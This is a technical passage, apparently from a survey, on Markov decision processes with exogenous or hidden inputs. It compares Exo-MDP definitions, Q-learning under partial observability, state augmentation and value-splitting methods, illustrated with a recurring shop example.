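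Singh and colleagues proved that Q-learning also converges when states are hidden and the policy that collects the data is fixed. It converges to the solution of an artificial MDP built from the apparent rewards and transition probabilities, so the result depends on that policy. They conjectured that Q-learning would generally not find even the best deterministic memoryless policy.

An example in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2024) confirms this. The system has six hidden states, but the learner sees only two different observations. Q-learning learned policies with values of 0.0, 1.064 and 2.633 from three data policies that differed only in how often they chose each action. The last value is the highest that any deterministic memoryless policy can achieve, but a policy that alternates between two such policies can achieve 6.793. A version of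 Q-learning designed to find alternating policies reached 6.793 with one data policy, but only 1.064 and 0.532 with two others.

Later work has extended the convergence result without removing this limitation. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments* (2022) and *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) prove convergence well beyond the 1994 setting. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2025) covers the regularised versions of Q-learning common in practice, which change the objective, for instance to encourage exploration. These versions typically learn random policies, which helps when the best memoryless policy is random.

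Velicheti, Bose and Başar (2026) prove the most general of these results in *Adaptive Agent Design*. They show that a regularised form of Q-learning converges whatever kind of memory the environment has, provided that the data settle into a stable long-run pattern. They warn that the learned policy is optimal only for the artificial MDP. Part of its shortfall in the real environment comes from the regularisation, and the designer can make that part as small as desired. The rest comes from what the learner's state leaves out and has no proven bound in a general environment.

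Control theorists use the term filter stability for cases where old information loses its influence fast enough. The differences in the shop, which shrink from 0.161 to 0.054 to 0.015, are an example. Under filter stability, a learner that uses a long enough window of past observations is guaranteed to come close to the optimum.

With a short window, the known bounds can be too loose to be useful. The 2024 paper by Sinha and colleagues bounds the loss by 2/(1−γ) times the largest error in the expected reward, plus a similar term for the transitions. If the shopkeeper remembers one day, then after a long run of low days followed by one high day, the expected reward from the delivery is −16.2, but in the artificial MDP it is 4.4. With γ = 0.9, the first term alone is about 20 × 20.6 = 412, while even a shopkeeper who saw the regime every morning could expect a total of only 100.

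Q-learning can still find the right values when the Markov property fails. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that it does so if all histories that share a visible state have the same optimal value for each action. The shop does not meet this condition, because the delivery is worth 10.1 after one history and −6.0 after another that ends in the same visible state.

### An input that never changes

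A fixed but unknown quantity is the extreme case of a hidden input with memory. Suppose the shop's regime is equally likely to start busy or quiet and never switches. Each high day then multiplies the odds of a busy regime by 4 and each low day divides them by 4, so a day from last year affects the odds as much as yesterday does.

In an MDP whose state is yesterday's demand, the chance of high demand after a high day is 0.68. But after ten high days in a row the chance is almost exactly 0.8, and after nine low days and one high day it is almost exactly 0.2. Taking the delivery after every high day earns 4 per day, averaged over the two possible regimes. A shopkeeper who remembers all past sales soon knows the regime and earns close to 10 per day.

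The shopkeeper in the previous section was in the same position, because the chance of high demand, either 0.5 or 0.7, was a hidden input that never changed.

Reinforcement learning researchers often study this case with a T-shaped maze. The colour of the first square shows whether the goal is up or down at the far end of a corridor, and the squares in between all look the same. Allen and colleagues point out that an MDP on the visible squares predicts that going up at the junction succeeds half the time. In any single run, the colour of the first square determines whether going up succeeds. A learner that remembers only a fixed number of recent steps fails once the corridor is long enough, because the colour drops out of its memory before it reaches the junction.

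An unknown constant is easier to handle if the decision-maker faces only one long run. If a shop's regime never switches, its days are independent, and the chance of high demand is either 0.8 or 0.2 every day. The shopkeeper can eventually tell which by counting the high-demand days, and an MDP with that probability is correct for that shop. An MDP with a single fixed probability is wrong only while the shopkeeper is still uncertain, or if someone estimates the probability from the records of many shops.

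## Models that write the input process out

Several models from control engineering, operations research and reinforcement learning keep the input as a separate quantity, which the standard notation for an MDP does not. They differ in when the decision-maker sees the input, whether the input may depend on its own past values, and what else the decision-maker knows.

To compare these models, we use s for the part of the system that actions can affect, which many papers call the endogenous state, and w for the input, or exogenous part. In period t, the input wₜ helps determine how sₜ changes to sₜ₊₁.

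### Inputs that arrive after the decision

The disturbance model of stochastic control consists of the transition function introduced earlier, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ,aₜ,wₜ), and a loss for each state and action. The engineer knows f and looks for the policy with the lowest expected total loss. According to Powell, the most common version adds the noise as a separate term: sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ,aₜ) + wₜ.

Suppose the next state is s + a + w, where the disturbance w averages zero, and the loss is a² plus the square of the next state. The expected loss is a² + (s + a)² + Var(w), which is smallest at a = −s/2. A larger variance raises the expected loss but does not change the best action. If the next disturbance can be predicted from past ones to average m, however, the best action is −(s + m)/2, and a controller that uses only s misses it by m/2.

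Powell builds on this model and describes every sequential decision problem by five elements:

- The state variables contain everything needed to compute the reward, the constraints and the next state. They include physical quantities such as stock, other information such as prices, and beliefs about unknown quantities.
- The decision variables are what the policy chooses, given the state.
- The exogenous information is what first becomes known after the decision.
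- The transition function f gives the next state.
- The objective is usually the highest expected total reward over all policies.

Powell's example is a battery connected to a wind farm and the electricity grid. The state consists of the energy in the battery, the wind power, the demand and the grid price. The exogenous information is the changes in wind power and demand, and the new price. If the next price depends on the last three prices plus a random error, those three prices belong in the state and only the error is new information. The input can therefore depend on its past values, as long as the state contains whatever helps to predict it.

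Powell also allows the exogenous information to depend on the state and the decision. *The universal modeling framework*, a web page that sets out the same five elements, shows this dependence by writing the information as Wₜ₊₁(Sₜ,xₜ), where xₜ is the decision. "Exogenous" then means only that the information arrives from outside after the decision, and actions may still influence it.

In the stricter Exo-MDP of Sinclair and colleagues, the next input has probability P(wₜ|w₁,…,wₜ₋₁), which depends on earlier inputs but not on actions. The decision-maker knows the transition function f and the reward function r(s,a,w), so only the input distribution is unknown. When the decision-maker acts, the state consists of sₜ and all earlier inputs.

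Their main application is placing virtual machines, which are software versions of whole computers, on a cloud operator's physical servers. The operator knows how a placement changes a server's free capacity but not which requests will come next. Requests follow daily and weekly patterns, with extreme short-term fluctuations.

Other models treat past inputs differently. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) keeps all past demands in the state, while *Learning Advantage Function Surrogates via Convex Conjugate Matching* (2026) keeps a fixed number of recent inputs. In the Exo-MDP of Wan and colleagues, inputs are independent, so past inputs don't help predict future ones, and the decision-maker may never see the inputs.

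### Inputs seen before the decision, or never

Mao and colleagues define an input-driven MDP by three ingredients:

- the transition probabilities p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ,wₜ),
- the reward r(sₜ,aₜ,wₜ),
- the input process P(wₜ₊₁|w₀,…,wₜ).

The learner need not know any of them, and the next state can be random even when the input is fixed. Sinclair and colleagues therefore describe their own model as a special case in which the dynamics and rewards are known.

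Mao and colleagues study two cases. In the first, the input is a Markov process, so its next value depends only on its current one, and the decision-maker sees both the state sₜ and the input wₜ before acting. In the second, the input's next value may depend on its whole history, and the decision-maker sees only sₜ. Their simulated robots include a walker that senses the force of the wind and a runner that cannot sense the buoyancy of the floating tiles it runs on. When the researchers hid the wind force from the walker, its performance dropped slightly.

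A late input does not quite fit either case, because the decision-maker learns it only after acting. The modeller can handle this by recording past inputs in s. Mao and colleagues include a history of network speeds in the visible state for a video-streaming task, where the video player must choose the quality of the next piece of video before knowing the network speed.

### Inputs that are part of the state

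Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, start from an ordinary MDP and ask whether part of its state is exogenous. They write e for the endogenous part and x for the exogenous part, and require

P(e′,x′|e,x,a) = P(x′|x) · P(e′|e,x,a).

In the notation used above, this is

p(s′,w′|s,w,a) = P(w′|w) · p(s′|s,w,a).

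The input changes on its own, while the rest of the state changes in response to the action and the current input. The decision-maker sees both parts of the state before acting.

This product does not fit late demand. Suppose a shop has 5 units in stock, orders 3 more and records each day's demand in its state. If demand is then 6, the new state has a stock of 2 and a recorded demand of 6. The new stock depends on the new demand, but in the formula it can depend only on the old demand.

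For their main result, Dietterich and colleagues also assume that the reward is the sum of an exogenous part, which depends only on w, and an endogenous part. The value of a state then splits into the same two parts, and the best policy for the endogenous reward is also best for the total reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Exogenous States and Rewards* (2023) uses the same condition.

For example, suppose a sign showed the shopkeeper each morning whether the regime was busy or quiet. The delivery would be worth 20 on a busy day and −40 on a quiet one, so the best policy would be to take it only on busy days. If the shop's other trade brought in 500 on busy days and 200 on quiet ones regardless of deliveries, the shopkeeper could ignore those amounts and still find this policy.

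Efroni, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information*, make a much stronger assumption. In their ExoMDP,

p(s′,w′|s,w,a) = P(w′|w) · p(s′|s,a),

and the reward is r(s,a). The exogenous part affects neither the rest of the state nor the reward. Their example is a person walking along a forest trail while birds fly overhead. The birds' movements have memory, but they are irrelevant to the walk.

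The learner sees a long list of features and does not know which ones matter. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are over a million possible states. If only three features matter, a learner who knew which ones could work with just eight states. Careless exploration makes the relevant features harder to find. For example, if the walker turns left whenever a bird appears, the walker's position becomes correlated with the birds, even though neither directly affects the other.

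*Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) uses the same product as Dietterich and colleagues but assumes that the learner already knows p(s′|s,w,a). A small investor, for instance, knows exactly how a trade changes their holdings of shares and cash, but has to learn how prices move.

### One name for incompatible models

The table compares the models.

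| Model | When the decision-maker sees the input | Memory | Affects the reward | Dynamics known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance model | Not before the decision | None | Through the next state | Yes |
| Five elements (Powell) | After | Any, if the state contains it | Yes | Not always |
| Input-driven MDP, input seen (Mao and colleagues) | Before | Markov | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Input-driven MDP, input unseen (Mao and colleagues) | Never | Any | Yes | Not necessarily |
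| Exogenous-state MDP (Dietterich and colleagues) | Before | Markov | Yes | No |
| ExoMDP (Efroni and colleagues) | Before, but mixed with other features | Markov | No | No |
| Exo-MDP (Sinclair and colleagues) | After | Any | Yes | Yes |
| Exo-MDP (Wan and colleagues) | After or never | None | Yes | Yes |
| Partially controllable MDP (Maran and colleagues) | Before | Markov | Yes | Yes, apart from the input |

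The names Exo-MDP and ExoMDP cover models with incompatible assumptions. The shop's demand is a standard input in the model of Sinclair and colleagues, but it does not fit the model of Wan and colleagues because it depends on past demand. In the model of Efroni and colleagues, it would count as endogenous because it affects the reward, even though deliveries do not affect it.

The literature often blurs these differences. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* assumes that the input is Markov and part of the state, and cites Dietterich, Efroni, Sinclair and Powell together as sources for its model. Before applying a theorem about Exo-MDPs, a reader has to check which definition the theorem uses.

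Sinclair and colleagues argue that the models of Dietterich and Efroni do not suit resource problems, because filtering out the input leaves policies that ignore demand. This is a fair objection to using the model of Efroni and colleagues for such problems, but it is less fair to Dietterich and colleagues, whose theorem removes only the exogenous part of the reward. The input stays in the state of the remaining MDP, so the policy can still respond to it.

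### The shop in two of the models

In the Exo-MDP of Sinclair and colleagues, the shop looks like this:

- s has only one value.
- w is the day's demand.
- r is the profit or loss on the day's delivery, or 0 without one.
- P(wₜ|w₁,…,wₜ₋₁) gives the chance of high demand after each possible sales history.

The regime does not appear in the model. It matters only because it makes past demand informative about future demand, and the probabilities P(wₜ|w₁,…,wₜ₋₁) already include that information. A policy may use the whole sales history, so it can earn at least the 3.3 per day possible with two days of memory.

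In the input-driven MDP with an unseen input, the same shop looks different:

- s is yesterday's demand, which the shopkeeper sees.
- w is a pair, today's regime and today's demand.
- The next state is the demand in that pair.
- r is the same as before.

Now that the regime is explicit, three numbers describe the input process: the chance that the regime persists, and the chance of high demand in each regime. A table of P(wₜ|w₁,…,wₜ₋₁) would instead need over a billion entries for the thirty-first day alone, one for each possible history of 30 days.

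However, Mao and colleagues define a policy in this case as a rule that depends only on sₜ. The best rule of this kind earns 2.2 per day, the same as with one day of memory. To reach 3.3, the modeller would have to add the demand of the day before yesterday to s. The two descriptions give the shop the same probabilities and rewards but allow different policies.

### Testing whether an input is exogenous

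All the stricter definitions require that the decision-maker's actions leave the input's probabilities unchanged. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (Rapsch, 2025) gives a more general definition, in which exogenous uncertainty explains the parts of an outcome that do not come from anyone's decisions but still matter to those decisions. The birds over the forest trail would not qualify, because they do not matter to the decisions.

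A practical test is whether the input would have had the same probabilities if the decision-maker had acted differently. The answer often depends on the size of the decision-maker. Sinclair and colleagues say that requests in resource problems are independent of decisions only "to a first-order approximation".

Suppose that every 1,000 shares sold permanently lower a stock's price by 1. A trader who sells 10 shares lowers it by 0.01 and can treat the price as an input. A fund that sells 2,000 shares lowers it by 2. If the price would otherwise have risen from 100 to 101, the fund sees 99 and might wrongly conclude that the market fell.

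The fund can repair its model by using as input the price that the stock would have had without the fund's trades. It can calculate this price by adding its own effect back to the quoted price, then subtract the effect when calculating what a sale earns. Maran and colleagues cite work by Almgren and Chriss showing that, under mild assumptions, a change to the reward can account for both temporary and permanent effects on the price. The fund must know how large its effect is, which is harder to determine than a quoted price.

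Traffic raises the same problem. In slides for their 2018 paper, Dietterich and colleagues describe a car learning to drive its owner to work. The travel time depends mostly on other drivers. One car hardly affects traffic, but a navigation service that advises thousands of drivers does.

Suppose 1,000 drivers can choose between a main road that always takes 25 minutes and a short cut that takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars on it. With 250 cars on the short cut, it takes 15 minutes, so any one driver on the main road would save 10 minutes by switching. If the service treated the 15 minutes as an input and sent everyone onto the short cut, the trip would take 30 minutes. The service therefore has to include the effect of its advice in f, but the number of people who set out that morning can remain an input.

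If a shop has 5 units and 8 customers each want one, it sells 5. With 8 units it would have sold 8. Sales therefore depend on how much the shop stocks, so they are not an input, but demand can still be one. Wan and colleagues model this situation by treating demand as unobserved.

The other problem arises if the three disappointed customers never come back, because future demand is then no longer an input. The modeller can add the number of regular customers to s and use each customer's wish to buy as the input. Wan and colleagues mention a similar effect in ride-sharing, where passengers leave a platform that has no drivers available, and they discuss extending their model to inputs that depend on the action.

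An input that partly depends on the decision maker's actions can sometimes be fixed by splitting it in two. Maran and colleagues treat the net flow of water into a reservoir, including losses from evaporation, as an input. They point out that evaporation depends on the surface area and therefore on the water level, which the operator controls. Their assumption that the operator doesn't affect the net flow holds if the reservoir's walls are nearly vertical and evaporation is small. Otherwise, the modeller can keep rain and river flow as inputs and calculate evaporation from the water level.

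### Decision-dependent uncertainty

Operations researchers call uncertainty decision-dependent when a decision changes the probabilities of uncertain events. Such events do not meet the definition of an input, but an MDP can still represent them if its state includes everything about earlier actions that affects those probabilities.

Multi-stage stochastic programs are optimisation models for planning a series of decisions while uncertain data are gradually revealed. They usually take the probabilities as fixed. *MDP modeling for multi-stage stochastic programs* (Morton, Dowson and Pagnoncelli, 2025) extends them so that decisions can change the probabilities.

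The approach starts with a policy graph, whose nodes represent conditions such as high or low market demand. At each node, the planner sees a random outcome, chooses an action and passes a physical state, such as the remaining stock, to the next node. A table gives the probability of each possible next node. In MDP terms, the state is the physical state together with the node.

In an ordinary policy graph, the planner's decisions don't affect this table. Morton and colleagues add a decision that changes it. In one of their examples, a seller decides each week whether to advertise. Ignoring discounting, the chance of high demand next week is as follows.

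| This week's demand | Without advertising | With advertising |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Low | 0.5 | 0.7 |

In the long run, a seller who always advertises has high demand in 0.7/0.9, or about 78%, of weeks, compared with 50% for one who never does. Suppose a week of high demand earns 10 more than a week of low demand. Counting only the following week, advertising is worth 3 when demand is high now and 2 when it is low. If advertising costs 2.5, it pays only when demand is high.

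This extension makes the problem harder to solve. Stochastic dual dynamic programming, a standard method for large problems of this kind, approximates future costs from below with straight lines or planes. It relies on the cost being convex, meaning that the cost halfway between two stock levels is never more than the average of the costs at those levels.

A choice between two sets of probabilities can destroy convexity. Suppose the future cost of a stock x is (x − 2)² with advertising and (x − 6)² without. Both functions are convex, but the seller will choose the lower one at each x. The resulting cost is 0 at stocks of 2 and 6 but 4 at a stock of 4, so it is not convex.

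Morton and colleagues deal with this by solving a convex approximation. Researchers in the line of work they follow then test the resulting policy on the original problem. The policy may not be optimal, but the method can handle thousands of continuous decision variables. The number of nodes and the number of random outcomes at each node must both be around 100 or fewer.

A decision can also affect what the planner learns without affecting the uncertain quantity. In another of their examples, a cheese maker does not know whether demand at the weekly market is generally high or low and learns about it only by paying to attend. Attending does not change the demand, so demand is still an input.

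Morton and colleagues note that a modeller can always rewrite a decision-dependent model as a decision-independent one with a larger state, but they prefer the decision-dependent form because it is more convenient and clearer. The lifting construction described earlier is one way to rewrite the model of a cheese maker whose advertising changes demand. Each week's input becomes a pair of demands, one with advertising and one without, and the decision determines which occurs.

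The pair is formally exogenous, but the cheese maker observes only one of the two demands each week. After a week with advertising, the sales records do not show what demand would have been without it. The original shop's demand record has no such gap, so the shopkeeper can use it to work out what any delivery policy would have earned on those days.

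## When the input can be put into the state or left out

A modeller can represent an input with memory in an MDP if the decision-maker sees it in time. Suppose that the current input w is visible before the decision, and that the probabilities of the next input w′ depend only on w. Take the pair (s,w) as the state. After any history that ends in this pair,

Pr(s′,w′ | history, a) = P(w′|w) · 1{f(s,a,w) = s′}.

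The right-hand side depends on the past only through s and w, so the pair (s, w) has the Markov property. The reward r(s,a,w) also depends only on the pair and the action. Mao and colleagues prove the same result when the next state is random even for a given input, replacing the last factor with p(s′|s,a,w).

A late input requires a small change. Let v be the last input that the decision-maker has seen, and w the one still to come. The state is now (s,v), and

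Pr(s′,w | history, a) = P(w|v) · 1{f(s,a,w) = s′}.

The average reward is Σ P(w|v) · r(s,a,w). This is why the second shop, whose demand depends only on the previous day's demand, is an MDP.

### Longer memory and delayed reports

If the next input depends on the last k inputs, the state must contain all k of them. Each period, the newest input enters the list and the oldest drops out, so the new list depends only on the old list and the new input. With n visible states and m possible inputs, there are n · mᵏ augmented states. With 10 stock levels and 10 demand levels, there are 100 states if k = 1, but 100 million if daily demand depends on the past week (k = 7).

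A delay in observing the input can also increase the number of states. Suppose that the input depends only on its previous value, but the decision-maker learns each value d periods late. The visible states since the last reported input may contain clues about the inputs not yet reported. A sudden fall in stock, for example, suggests high demand. The augmented state therefore contains the last reported input, the visible states from that input's period to the present, and the actions taken in between. With 10 inputs, 10 visible states and 10 actions, there are 100 augmented states without a delay, 10,000 with a delay of one period and a million with a delay of two. If the visible states contain no clues, the last reported input and the current visible state are enough, and the delay adds no states.

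### The shop with a revealed regime

Suppose that a trade association tells the shopkeeper each morning whether yesterday's regime was busy or quiet. After a busy day, the regime is busy again with probability 0.9, so the chance of high demand is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

After a quiet day it is 0.26. The delivery is worth 14 after a busy day and −34 after a quiet one, so the shopkeeper takes it only after busy days. Half of all days are busy, so the average gain is 7 per day. Yesterday's sales add nothing to the report, because they could only have helped the shopkeeper guess yesterday's regime, which the report already gives. An MDP with two states, "yesterday was busy" and "yesterday was quiet", therefore represents the problem exactly.

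Earlier or later news changes the gain.

| What the shopkeeper knows in the morning | Chance of high demand | Average gain per day |
|---|---|---|
| The last two days' sales | 0.701, 0.540, 0.460 or 0.299 | 3.3 |
| The regime two days ago and yesterday's sales | 0.727, 0.592, 0.408 or 0.273 | 4.7 |
| Yesterday's regime | 0.74 or 0.26 | 7 |
| Today's regime | 0.8 or 0.2 | 10 |
| Today's demand | 1 or 0 | 20 |

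In the second row, yesterday's sales do matter. If the regime was busy two days ago, the delivery is worth 12.7 after a day of high demand but −0.8 after a day of low demand.

A report of a busy regime loses value as it ages. If the shopkeeper had no other information, the delivery would be worth 20 when the report is about today, 14 when it is one day old, and 9.2, 5.4 and 2.3 when it is two, three and four days old. At five days, the delivery would be worth slightly less than nothing. *Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making* (2026) proves that the value of additional information declines geometrically in a related problem, in which a decision-maker repeatedly guesses the state of a Markov chain and learns whether each guess was right. The result holds for ergodic chains, where the starting state has less and less effect over time. A regime that never switched would not be ergodic,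 and an old report about it would be as useful as a new one.

### The whole history as the state

Even without any reports, the shopkeeper could restore the Markov property by treating the entire sales record as the state. Tomorrow's record is today's record plus one entry, so the current state contains everything from the past that could help predict the next state. *Sufficient Markov Decision Processes with Alternating Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that the same method works for almost any decision process. *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (2022) recommends a limited version, which adds only as much of the past to the state as the process depends on.

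When a hidden input has memory, an MDP on the visible state therefore fails, but some other MDP can always represent the problem. For a short problem, the larger model can even be practical. Over a ten-day season, the shopkeeper could have only 1,023 possible records when making a decision, counting the empty one on the first morning, and a computer can work backward through all of them.

Over a year, however, the number of possible records grows to 2³⁶⁵, or about 10¹¹⁰. No record occurs twice in the life of one shop, because each is a day longer than the last. A learner that estimates the value of a state by averaging over repeated visits would therefore never have a second visit to average. The table of transition probabilities is not fixed either, since every new day adds states to the model.

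With a small state, data can also contradict the Markov property, as two days of sales contradict the MDP based on one day. When the state is the whole history, the property holds by definition, so data can't test it. The modeller still has to supply P(w|h), the chance of each input w after each history h, and the Markov property no longer helps to find it. In the shop, three numbers determine all these chances, but they come from the description of the regime, not from calling the history a state.

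### What a summary of the past must predict

Some summaries keep more of the past than the visible state does, but less than the whole history. Mahajan (2019), in *Information state (and its approximations) for stochastic control*, traces this idea to work on the concept of state by Nerode in 1958 and Witsenhausen in 1976. In a system without randomness, two histories lead to the same state if every possible sequence of future inputs would produce the same outputs after both, so the state keeps only the differences between histories that can affect future outputs.

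With randomness, this definition of "state" has two versions, which correspond to the two standard ways of writing an MDP. One requires the same outputs for every sequence of future actions and noise, which leads to the transition function s′ = f(s,a,w). The other requires only the same probabilities of outputs for every sequence of future actions, which leads to p(s′|s,a).

A decision-maker who only wants the highest expected total reward needs less than a forecast of every output. Let hₜ be the history and zₜ a summary computed from it. As noted earlier, the summary must predict both the expected reward and its own next value as well as the history does. Mahajan writes this as two conditions that must hold for every action:

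1. E[rₜ | hₜ, aₜ] = E[rₜ | zₜ, aₜ];
2. Pr(zₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ) = Pr(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ).

When a summary z meets both conditions, some policy based on z is as good as the best policy based on the whole history. The proof works backward from the last period, as it did for independent inputs. The first condition ensures that the expected reward of each action depends only on z. The second ensures that the probabilities of the next summary also depend only on z, and that next summary determines all later value.

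The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose a caterer hears on Monday whether Wednesday's party will be large or small, and must order the food on Tuesday. On Monday and Tuesday, the caterer's notes contain only the day of the week. On Wednesday, they contain the order and the size of the party. These notes are enough to predict each day's reward, since Tuesday's bill depends only on the order. But Tuesday's notes are not enough to predict what Wednesday's will contain, because they leave out the party size the caterer heard on Monday. Someone relying only on the notes would order the food without knowing the size of the party.

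In the shop, yesterday's regime meets both conditions if the shopkeeper learns it each morning. If the regime stays hidden, the shopkeeper's belief about it meets both conditions. Yesterday's demand alone meets neither condition.

Mahajan also analyses summaries that meet the conditions only approximately. The errors add up over the remaining periods, and each error in predicting the next summary is weighted by how strongly later value depends on that summary. A modeller can therefore start from a convenient summary, such as the last few observations, and calculate how much value it could lose.

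### Outside events with long memory

*Reinforcement Learning under External Influence* (Ayyagari, Eega and Dukkipati, 2023) studies this kind of truncation for outside events that the decision-maker sees, such as changes in interest rates. An event may affect the system for a long time and make further events more likely. The state of the exact MDP consists of the visible state and all past events, so it has infinite dimension.

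One result assumes that old events gradually lose their influence. Changing one event that is at least t periods old may shift the probabilities of the next state by at most Mₜ and those of the next event by at most Nₜ, measured in total variation (the largest change in the probability of any set of outcomes). If Mₜ and Nₜ each have a finite sum over all t, then for any permitted loss ε > 0, some policy that uses only the visible state and the events of the last T periods comes within ε of the best possible value. T is large enough if the sums of Mₜ and of Nₜ beyond T are both less than ε(1−γ)²/4.

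Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, so no policy can earn more than 10 in total. To keep the loss to at most 1, both sums must be less than 0.0025.

| Mₜ and Nₜ | Window that guarantees a loss of at most 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.5ᵗ | 9 periods |
| 0.8ᵗ | 34 periods |
| 1/t² | about 400 periods |
| 1/t | no guarantee, because the sum is infinite |

Shorter windows may work in practice, because the theorem allows for the worst case. But even a window of 34 periods with one yes-or-no event in each has about 17 billion possible sequences. The paper therefore analyses learners that estimate values with a formula instead of a table.

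The shop's sales record satisfies the theorem's assumptions if we treat each day's demand as an outside event. An old sale changes the log-odds of a busy regime, and this effect shrinks by at least a fifth each day.

Ayyagari and colleagues also analyse policy iteration, a method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. In an ordinary MDP, no round makes the policy worse. With a truncated history, a round can lower the value, but by no more than 4/(1−γ)³ times the sum of Mₜ + Nₜ beyond the window. In the first row of the table, a window of 9 periods gives a bound of 15.6, which is useless because no value exceeds 10. With 14 periods the bound is 0.49. They prove that the value can fall only in states where the policy already comes close to satisfying the Bellman equation, so early rounds, when there is still much to improve, are the least affected.

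### Information that cannot help

Some inputs can be left out of the state. Feinberg (2005), in *On State Space Reduction in Sequential Decision Processes*, divides the state into two parts, x and y, and shows that a controller who sees both can ignore y if two conditions hold. The first is that, given the past of x and the past actions, the past and present of y do not help predict the next x. The second is that the objective depends only on x and the actions. The probabilities may depend on the whole past of x, so the result is not limited to MDPs.

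The proof replaces any policy that uses y with one that does not. After each history of x and actions, the new policy chooses each action with the old policy's probability of choosing it, averaged over y. For example, suppose a shopkeeper takes deliveries only on sunny mornings, and each morning is sunny with probability 0.3, independently of everything else. A shopkeeper who ignored the weather and took a delivery each morning with probability 0.3 would have the same probability of every sequence of deliveries and sales, and so would earn the same on average. If sunny weather tended to last, the new policy would have to take a delivery more often on the day after another delivery, but it still would not need to observe the weather.

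Feinberg applies the theorem to a server that works through jobs arriving in batches. Running the server and switching it on or off both cost money, and waiting work has a cost that depends only on the total workload. Earlier research had shown that a controller who sees only the workload should switch the server on when the workload reaches some level D and off when no work is left. By the theorem, this policy remains optimal if the controller also sees how many jobs are waiting and how long each will take. If the cost depended on the number of waiting jobs, the second condition would fail and the controller would need to count them.

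The first condition concerns prediction, not causes. A newspaper's announcement of a street festival may bring no customers to the shop, because everyone has already heard about the festival. The shopkeeper should still read the announcement if it helps to predict the day's demand.

### Separating the reward from the decision

Dietterich and colleagues show how to remove part of an input's effect when the input itself has to stay. In their model, where the reward is a sum r_exo(w) + r_end(s,w,a), the value of a state splits into V_exo(w) + V_end(s,w), with

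V_exo(w) = r_exo(w) + γ Σ P(w′|w) · V_exo(w′)
V_end(s,w) = maxₐ { r_end(s,w,a) + γ Σ P(w′|w) · p(s′|s,w,a) · V_end(s′,w′) }.

The first sum runs over w′ and the second over s′ and w′. Substituting the split into the right-hand side of the ordinary Bellman equation proves this, because the terms with r_exo and V_exo are the same for every action and can move outside the maximum. The first equation then contains no decision, and any policy that solves the second also solves the whole problem.

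In the shop with a sign that shows today's regime, the other trade brings in 500 on busy days and 200 on quiet ones. With γ = 0.9, the values are as follows.

| Today's regime | Other trade, V_exo | Deliveries, V_end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 4,035.7 | 135.7 | 4,171.4 |
| Quiet | 2,964.3 | 64.3 | 3,028.6 |

The other trade accounts for over 95% of the total, but the shopkeeper can ignore it when deciding on deliveries.

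But the regime still appears in V_end. If the shopkeeper removed it from the delivery problem as well, only one state would remain, in which the delivery is worth −10 on average. The shopkeeper would then do best never to take the delivery, and would lose the whole gain of 10 per day. The exogenous state can be left out only if it affects neither r_end nor the transitions of s. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021) covers that narrower case, in which an optimal policy can ignore the input.

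The split can also shorten calculations. Value iteration starts with a guess for the value of each state and applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values settle. Adding an amount C(w) to the value of every state with input w changes the expected future value of all actions equally, because actions do not affect w. An algorithm can therefore subtract an amount that depends only on w in each round without changing any decision. Relative value iteration, an older method, subtracts the same number from the value of every state. *Computationally Efficient Methods for Solving Discrete-time Dynamic models with Continuous Actions* (2024) describes endogenous value iteration, proposed by Bray, as a generalisation that subtracts a separate number for each value of the input.

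The shop with the sign is an extreme example. Ordinary value iteration needs 44 rounds to reduce the initial error to 1%. Relative value iteration needs 15, because it only has to find the difference between the busy and quiet values. Endogenous value iteration has nothing left to calculate, because deliveries do not affect the next day's state. Bray (2019), in *Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Variables*, shows that endogenous value iteration is never slower than relative value iteration, and is faster when the endogenous variables settle into their long-run pattern sooner than the exogenous ones. Dietterich and colleagues credit an earlier manuscript by Bray with a result similar to theirs, but say they do not know how to use his techniques when the transition probabilities have to be learned.

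### Finding exogenous variables in data

A real system's sensors may not show the exogenous part separately. In one of Dietterich and colleagues' test problems, the learner receives two readings. The first is 0.4 times the exogenous variable plus 0.6 times the endogenous one, and the second is 0.7 times the exogenous variable plus 0.3 times the endogenous one. Actions influence both readings, but subtracting the first from twice the second gives the exogenous variable.

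Their two algorithms search recorded data for such combinations. A combination counts as exogenous if, once its current value is known, neither the action nor the rest of the state helps to predict its next value. The algorithms test this by checking that partial correlations are below 0.05. The global algorithm starts by testing the whole state, then tries smaller and smaller parts until one passes. The stepwise algorithm looks for one combination at a time, which needs less computation. With either algorithm, the learner then fits a linear formula that predicts the reward from the exogenous part, subtracts that prediction from the reward and trains on the remainder.

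The first experiment used five days of hourly data from a mobile phone network with 105 cells. The learner set the signal threshold at which phones may switch to another frequency band, and the reward fell as the share of users with low bandwidth rose. In a simulator built from these data, Q-learning with either algorithm converged in 165 steps. By then, ordinary Q-learning had achieved 73% of the same improvement, and it needed another 90 steps to achieve the rest.

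Subtracting the exogenous reward does not always reduce noise. If X is the total exogenous reward in a run and E the total endogenous reward, the variance of their sum is Var(X) + Var(E) + 2Cov(X,E). Removing X therefore reduces the variance only if Var(X) is greater than −2Cov(X,E). When the two rewards tend to move in opposite directions, they partly cancel out, so removing X can increase the variance.

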